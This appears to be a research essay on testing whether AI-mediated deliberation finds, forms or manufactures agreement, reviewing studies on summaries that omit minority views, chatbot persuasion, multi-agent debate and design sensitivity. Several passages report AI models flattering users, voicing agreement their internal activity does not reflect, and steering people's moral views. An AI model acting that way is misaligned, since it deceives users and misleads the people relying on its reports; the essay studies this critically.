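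Researchers have to measure a model's tendencies with the prompts that the exercise uses. The same model may lean differently as an interviewer or a mediator than it does on a questionnaire, so they can't simply subtract its questionnaire opinions from the result of the exercise.

### What summaries leave out

Suppose a town asks 200 residents whether an AI system should answer calls to its housing office. 120 welcome shorter waits, and 60 would accept the system if callers could still ask for a person. The other 20 object because the system would record calls, and some tenants ring about a violent partner. A model summarises the responses: "Residents broadly support the system, provided that staff remain available."

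The summary is accurate for 180 people and leaves out the objection of the other 20. Suppose residents rate from 0 to 1 how well it represents them, and the 180 give it 0.8 while the 20 give it 0.2, for an average of 0.74. A second version adds a sentence about recordings, which raises the 20's rating to 0.7 but lowers everyone else's to 0.78. The average rises only to 0.77, so a developer comparing averages might see little reason to prefer the second version. With the first version, the council could truthfully report that 90% of residents felt well represented, and might never discuss the recordings.

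Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested whether models lose minority views. They collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary of other people's opinions, including how well it represented their own. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how well a summary represents a given opinion, then used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

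For two of the questions, one about Donald Trump's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, they collected another 1,000 opinions each and identified minorities in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and counted everyone who said yes. Second, they used software to group the opinions on tariffs by stance and those on AI by topic, then mark the opinions in each group that had the fewest others close to them in meaning. One opinion marked this way was that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race.

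Minority opinions scored lower with both methods. These are the gaps between other opinions and minority ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| How the researchers identified minorities | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own judgement | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Unusual meaning | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With the software method, the average gap across all ten questions was 0.036. All 18 models had average gaps between 0.031 and 0.040, so choosing a different model would not have reduced the gap much. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was about 0.001, so the larger gap did not come from comparing a small group with a large one.

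A gap of 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 points on the five-point scale the human raters used. This could mean that summaries represent every unusual opinion slightly worse, or that they omit a few entirely. In the housing example, omission lowered the minority's score by 0.6. If every omission had the same effect, a gap of 0.036 would mean one extra omission for every 17 minority opinions. Either pattern could produce the same average, but the second is much worse for the people whose opinions are omitted.

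The two methods also found mostly different people, and fewer than one in ten of those in either minority were in both. Many who believed they were in a minority had fairly common opinions or wrote that they were unsure, while people with unusual ideas often didn't realise it. Neither group is quite like the 20 residents, who share one clear objection. A model might be more likely to pick up a point made by 20 people than one made by a single person, so the study doesn't show how often a summary would leave out a clear objection shared by 10% of people.

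Other limits make the result look less damaging to language models. The scoring model's ratings of individual summaries correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), though this was higher than for any general-purpose model. The researchers also had no human-written summaries to compare with, and an official condensing 1,000 comments into a page would probably drop rare points too.

Zhu and colleagues tested two of the models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B, on lists of 500 or 1,000 comments and found no consistent relation between a comment's position in the list and how well the models represented it. Average scores improved as the models received more comments, but only up to about 100. A single summary of 10,000 comments may therefore not make good use of them all.

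There is also evidence that a model can instead give minorities extra weight. The Habermas Machine's statements did this only after group members had criticised the first draft, so the chance to object may have mattered more than the system's fine-tuning on people's ratings. The 20 residents would have had that chance if the town had shown them the summary before the council read it.

### Do chatbots bring their users closer together?

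If a chatbot persuaded everyone of the same view, people who had never met would come to agree. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares chatbots' influence on people with that of four deliberative polls, including part of the weekend in Dallas. It uses 65 proposals from those polls, covering 12 topics that include taxes, voting and energy. Half of the topics concern chatbots themselves.

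They then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one a topic and one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot for about ten minutes on average, and the chatbot was not instructed to persuade them. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Support for proposals tended to shift in the same direction in the chatbot conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots influenced people in a broadly desirable way, though they acknowledge that the polls are not a perfectly neutral standard.

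However, the chatbots did not bring the parties closer together. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations (0.03 points wider). Opinions in general became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, while people in a mixed group have to listen to opponents.

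This counts against the simplest worry, that a persuasive model draws everyone towards one position. But a chatbot can increase measured agreement without narrowing the gap between the parties. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal at 7.0 on average and Republicans at 4.7, and a chatbot raises both by half a point. The gap is still 2.3 points, but the Republican average is now above the midpoint, so a researcher could report that both parties support the proposal.

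Repeating the exercise with another company's chatbot might not reveal the problem. The six chatbots changed people's opinions in much the same way, even though participants enjoyed some far more than others. If they all offer similar arguments, their influence will look like a stable fact about public opinion.

### When models debate one another

Models seem to agree readily when they talk to each other. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, held 362 debates between two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on topics from an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. One copy played an analyst who relied on evidence and the other an ethicist who focused on values. Neither was told to agree. The average similarity between their final positions was 0.88 out of 1 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven.

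This is the same kind of score that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, and Reza reports no baseline for it. Two texts about airport security will be fairly similar whatever their conclusions. Even a debate about film critics that Reza presents as polarised ended with a score of 0.77. So 0.88 probably means some real agreement, but much less than it appears to. A high score was not guaranteed, though. When Reza told two copies of a larger model, gpt-oss-20B, to be contrarian, many of their debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Scores rose when the moderator, also a model, tried to build consensus.

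Even the order of speaking can decide whether models agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models judge who was at fault in 1,000 dilemmas, chosen from the same Reddit forum because readers had disagreed about them. This is how often GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed in the first round:

| Order of answers | Agreed in the first round |
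|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 66% |
| Claude first, then GPT | Nearly 90% |
| GPT first, then Claude | 40% |

The models and the dilemmas were the same each time. GPT tended to follow an answer it had just seen, and Claude did not. Yet when both answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT changed its verdict in only 3.1% of the dilemmas and Claude in 28.2%. The order could also change the verdict. In debates among three models, GPT steered over 70% of the dilemmas towards the verdict that the writer was not at fault when it answered first and Claude answered last, but not when Claude answered second. All three orders are reasonable designs, so this agreement closely fits the definition of manufactured agreement.

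The models in that study are now old. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates between newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 of the survey questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected. On turns when models were instructed to look for common ground, they said they strongly agreed with the previous argument in 71% to 96% of their replies, depending on which models were debating. The range was only 10% to 19% on turns when they were instructed to test the other side's position hard.

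In more than nine out of ten comparisons, the newer models ended the debate with the same survey answer they had started with. They were therefore much less easily swayed than Sachdeva and van Nuenen's results might suggest, although each had committed to an answer before the debate began. The tone of a transcript is very weak evidence of whether its speakers have converged, and an organiser who counted friendly replies would report a consensus that the answers do not support.

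Models can also state agreement that their internal activity does not reflect. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) studied small models that gave up their answer to a factual question when every other model disagreed. Their internal activity often still contained the premise behind the original answer. Design mattered a lot here too, as one model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. The study tested factual questions rather than disputes about values, but a system whose agents cannot see their earlier answers may produce a lot of this kind of agreement.

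When the models in a debate share a bias and tend to conform, the group can settle firmly on the biased answer. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) finds that mixing different kinds of agents makes this less likely. The benefit presumably depends on how different the agents really are.

Debates like these are useful for finding faults in systems where AI delegates negotiate for people but, like simulated participants, they aren't evidence that real people agree. Even when models reproduce a known human result, the reason may be different. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Like people, all six rated this kind of direct harm as more acceptable after discussing it in small groups than on their own. But people in groups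 become more sensitive to the consequences, while the models either gave less weight to moral rules or treated strangers and loved ones more equally. A change that made a human group more cautious, such as a reminder of the rule against killing, might therefore affect a group of models differently.

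## How can one test whether agreement was found or made?

Found, formed and manufactured agreement can all end with 90% of participants approving the same text, so the result of one exercise cannot show which kind occurred. Researchers also need to know whether people already agreed, whether reasons changed their minds, and whether they would reach the same agreement in another fair exercise.

### Change one feature of the design

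The most direct test is to assign participants at random to versions of an exercise that differ in a single feature. Researchers can also vary two features together. Suppose they divide 800 people into four groups of 200, who judge either general or specific statements, from either model A or model B. This is how many approve:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General statements | 90% | 86% |
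| Specific statements | 60% | 54% |

Making the statements specific lowers approval by 30 points with model A and 32 with model B, an average of 31. Replacing model A with model B lowers approval by 4 points for general statements and 6 for specific ones, an average of 5. Generality therefore affects approval far more than the choice of model does. With groups of this size, chance alone could shift either average by about 6 points, so the choice of model may make no difference.

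The small difference between the models makes it unlikely that the agreement depends on something peculiar to model A. Both models could still share a tendency that produces it, and testing for that would require a third set of statements, written by people. The 31-point gap also does not show that the 90% was false, because the general and specific statements differ in what a person accepts by agreeing with them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to score language learners, similarly says that a paraphrased prompt with an added criterion is a different instrument.

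When repeating a study, it may be better to change the design than to keep it and recruit new participants, as researchers often do. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed projects that had varied only the population or only the design. The underlying effects typically varied by 0.06 standard deviations between populations and 0.23 between designs, though the second figure comes from only two papers. One of them, *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Across 18,123 participants, competition slightly reduced moral behaviour on average, but the results varied between designs far more than chance would explain.

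A test should also compare what people agreed on, not only how much they agreed. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, which was already high, but they changed how much some charities received.

### Generalizability theory

An exercise has many more than two features. Generalizability theory, which dates from the 1970s, treats each score as one draw from all the scores that equally acceptable designs could have produced. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the thing being measured and how much from the design.

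Suppose researchers want to know which of 40 statements have the most support. Let V be the variance between statements that shows up under every design. Let D be the variance that arises because some statements do better under one design than another, including chance error. If the researchers average the results of n designs, the generalizability coefficient is

G = V / (V + D/n)

A coefficient of 1 means that other acceptable designs would rank the statements identically, and 0 means that the ranking reflects only the designs. If V is 60 and D is 90, one design gives a coefficient of 0.4 and six give 0.8.

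This version of the coefficient is unaffected by anything that raises all the statements' scores equally. If a flattering interviewer adds ten points to each score, the ranking stays the same but every percentage is too high. Reporting that 90% of people agree requires a stricter version, which also counts such shifts as error.

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) applied the theory to the preferences of language models. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, using five kinds of prompt. Three models gave too few usable answers to include. For the rest, the coefficient was only 0.348 with all five kinds of prompt, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38. People may well be more consistent, but a similar analysis of values interviews would show how many interview designs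 are needed to support a claim about shared values.

Averaging reduces only the error from features that the researchers vary. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that repeating runs and varying prompts reduce the error from run-to-run and prompt differences, but not the error from relying on a single model. If GPT-4 had written a thousand stories for each pair of values in the abortion trial, the quirks of individual stories would have averaged out, but GPT-4's leanings would have remained.

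### Analysis across all reasonable specifications

Researchers can also list every reasonable choice and report the result of every combination, an approach called multiverse analysis or specification curve analysis. For example, three wordings, two interviewers, two models, three selection rules and two ways of counting dropouts make 72 combinations. The first three choices require new participants for 12 versions of the exercise. The other two only require recalculating results from the same answers, so there is little excuse for leaving them out. Shao did this kind of recalculation by counting silent group members in different ways.

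Some choices matter only in combination. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents to produce 4,392 analyses of one survey question about immigration and welfare. Some found a positive effect and others a negative one, and no single choice accounted for the difference. The main findings of *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of German and American opinion on AI moderation, held in every combination tested, but those combinations varied only which other characteristics the analysis adjusted for, so they could not show whether the questions affected the findings.

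Whoever draws up the list strongly influences the result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that explicit encouragement could substantially steer the conclusions AI analysts drew from the same data. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends using only analyses whose assumptions someone is prepared to defend. In a political dispute, people from both sides could approve the list before seeing any results.

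Reducing the results to a score, such as agreement in 50 of the 72 combinations, would be a mistake because adding ten near-copies of a favourable wording would raise the score without adding evidence. According to *IPMAN* (2026), the developers of multiverse analysis did not intend it to produce a single number or set a pass mark.

### Would the text suit any group?

Suppose two groups discuss the same question, and each rates its own group statement and the other group's without knowing which is which. If 85% endorse their own group's statement and 50% endorse the other, the system has captured something particular to each group. If 83% endorse the other, it has not. This could be because the statements are too vague for anyone to object to, or because both groups come from a public that really does agree. Checking how many realistic options each statement excludes would help distinguish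 these explanations.

Bakker and colleagues came close to this test when they secretly left out some members' opinions. But those members still belonged to the group, and the remaining opinions may have resembled theirs, so statements from a different group would be a harder test.

Another test has the system write two texts about the same group, one on its common ground and one on its deepest disagreement. Participants then say how accurately each describes the group. If 90% accept the first and 30% the second, the claim of consensus looks stronger. If 90% accept the first and 88% the second, both texts may be true, but a report that included only the first would be misleading. This test shows whether high endorsement means that a group is united, but not where the common ground came from. People might also accept an exaggerated account of their disagreement because it is well written.

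### Let participants correct or reject the text

Tessler and colleagues let participants criticise the group statement, and Klingefjord and colleagues let participants edit their own values cards. Both steps protect against obvious misrepresentation, but people can miss very large errors in descriptions of their own views.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a Swedish park a moral questionnaire. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements they had rated, so someone who had opposed mass surveillance of email now appeared to support it. When asked to read out and explain these answers, participants corrected only 47% of the reversals, and 69% of people accepted at least one. They often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. They did little better on specific issues (50% corrected) than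 on general principles (44%), so making a text more specific may not help people notice that it misstates their views.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a study during a Swedish election campaign in which people detected no more than 22% of the changes made to their answers. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports that when the method was repeated in Argentina, people were less confident about altered answers even when they did not notice the change. This is a reason to ask participants how sure they are as well as whether they approve.

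Organisers could also plant a few errors, tell participants afterwards, and use the results to correct their figures. If people object to 10% of ordinary texts and catch 47% of planted errors, about 21% of the ordinary texts are probably wrong. The true figure is higher if real errors are subtler than planted ones.

### Ask about cases held back from the exercise

Researchers could set aside some cases before an exercise begins, then afterward ask each participant privately how the group's rule applies to them. They would also need each participant's rulings on those cases from before the exercise, because people may already agree about easy ones. If the average share of people giving the same ruling rises from 70% to 72%, the rule has barely increased agreement on the cases. A rise from 70% to 88% would show that agreement on the rule extends to decisions about cases.

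The test exposes agreement that exists only in words. It does not show whether the model steered people towards the rule, since people can apply a manufactured rule consistently. Fish and colleagues tested new people rather than new cases by showing their abortion statements to a fresh sample of Americans. This could show whether the statements matched other people's views, but not whether those people would apply them in the same way.

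### Argue the opposite, and ask again later

Researchers can test any model for steering by giving a random half of the participants an equally strong case for the opposite view, as suggested for the abortion trial's stories. If both halves end up with the same opinion, either they already held it or the reasons for it were stronger.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a test like this with 124 people. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from the best overall consequences, and each participant discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them. Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in the weight they gave to rules and by 0.98 in the weight they gave to consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

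Lyu and colleagues see this persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. That may be right, but two organisers using chatbots that argued for opposite principles could each have reported lasting agreement. Asking people again later rules out politeness or a passing mood, but not the possibility that the chatbot produced the agreement. These chatbots were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment does not show that a mediator with balanced instructions would have the same effect.

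A retest also needs a control group, because people's moral choices vary even when nobody tries to persuade them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their second study, with 82 people, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the choice, but only 86% to 88% of the time when it was controversial. In a study of 404 people, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) found that answers to the same choice changed between 6% and 20% of the time. Some participants seemed to answer partly at random, while others came to consider fewer features of the patients. A changed answer may therefore reflect tiredness, a simpler method or better judgement.

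This instability can make agreement look more fragile than it is. Suppose all five members of a group usually give the same answer to a controversial question, each doing so 87% of the time. They will be unanimous in only about half of the sessions (0.87⁵ = 0.50). A researcher who saw them agree one week and split the next might wrongly conclude that their agreement had weakened.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) says that many of the ten teams the company funded found public opinion changing frequently, "even day-to-day". It gives no figures, and some of the change may have come from asking different people, since two random samples of 200 can easily differ by up to ten points by chance. It also says that one team's guidelines all had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. If opinion did change that often, the team would need to ask the same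 people again to know whether the support lasted.

### Did reasons produce the agreement?

A change of opinion does not prove that people weighed reasons. Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index, a political science measure of the connection between people's reasons and their conclusions. Participants rate 20 to 40 considerations and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then compare the two. If the correlations are 0.8 for ratings and 0.7 for rankings, the pair's conclusions fit their reasons. If they are −0.2 and 0.9, the two people want the same policies although they see the issue very differently.

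A group that disagrees can still score well on the index if its members' conclusions differ about as much as their reasons do. The index can therefore detect agreement without shared reasons, but not whether a model supplied both the reasons and the conclusions.

Researchers can also test a facilitator on a problem with a known answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem that they could solve reliably only by sharing what each member privately knew. With an AI facilitator, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without one. The facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and challenged early agreement, but it did not know who the best candidate was, so it could not lead the groups to the answer. Disputes about values have no known answer, and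 these participants earned a bonus for agreeing on the right candidate. Still, the result shows that an AI facilitator can increase agreement by helping people use better information.

### Which studies ran which tests?

A blank cell means that a study's main results include no such test.

| Study | One feature changed | Text shown to others | Opposite case argued | Held-back cases | Asked again later | Correct or reject |
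|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues) | Yes | | | | | Yes |
| Its earlier version (Bakker and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | | | | |
| Abortion trial (Klingefjord and colleagues) | Partly | | | Partly | | Yes |
| Five abortion statements (Fish and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | | | | |
| Moral chatbots (Lyu and colleagues) | Yes | | Yes | Partly | Yes | |
| Dallas deliberative poll | Partly | | | | Yes | |

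"Partly" marks tests that changed several things at once or only resembled the test described. Klingefjord and colleagues, for example, compared their method with two Polis consultations, which differed from it in almost every respect. Lyu and colleagues also measured opinions on public policies. These are new cases, but they don't test a rule that a group had agreed on. None of these six studies reports the deepest-disagreement test. The only study that included arguments for opposite positions was designed to study persuasion, and the exercises that produced the best-known claims of AI-assisted agreement did not include asking participants again weeks later.

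### How much dependence on design is too much?

If people partly construct their values when asked about them, even a fair exercise will not give the same results under every design. The kidney studies changed only the order of information, and answers to hard choices still varied. Asking how much a result changes, and under which designs, is therefore more useful than asking whether it changes.

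The answer depends on the claim being tested. In the two-by-two example, approval ranges from 54% to 90%. The claim that nearly everyone agrees holds only for the general statements. The claim that most people approve is much better supported, although 54% of 200 people is too close to half to be sure of a majority. An organiser could honestly report majority support for the general statements under both models, but not a consensus on how to apply them.

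A change in people's answers is easier to defend when it comes from hearing a patient who refused treatment than when it comes from seeing the options in a different order, because people may learn something relevant from the patient but not from the order.

Participants could help to judge the cases in between. When two versions of an exercise give different results, researchers could show everyone both versions, with the reasons people gave in each, and ask which answer they want to keep. If people from both versions settle on the same answer and keep it, that would be good evidence of formed agreement. If most people stay with their first answer, the outcome still depends on the original design. The order in which people see the versions could also affect their answers, so researchers would need to vary it.
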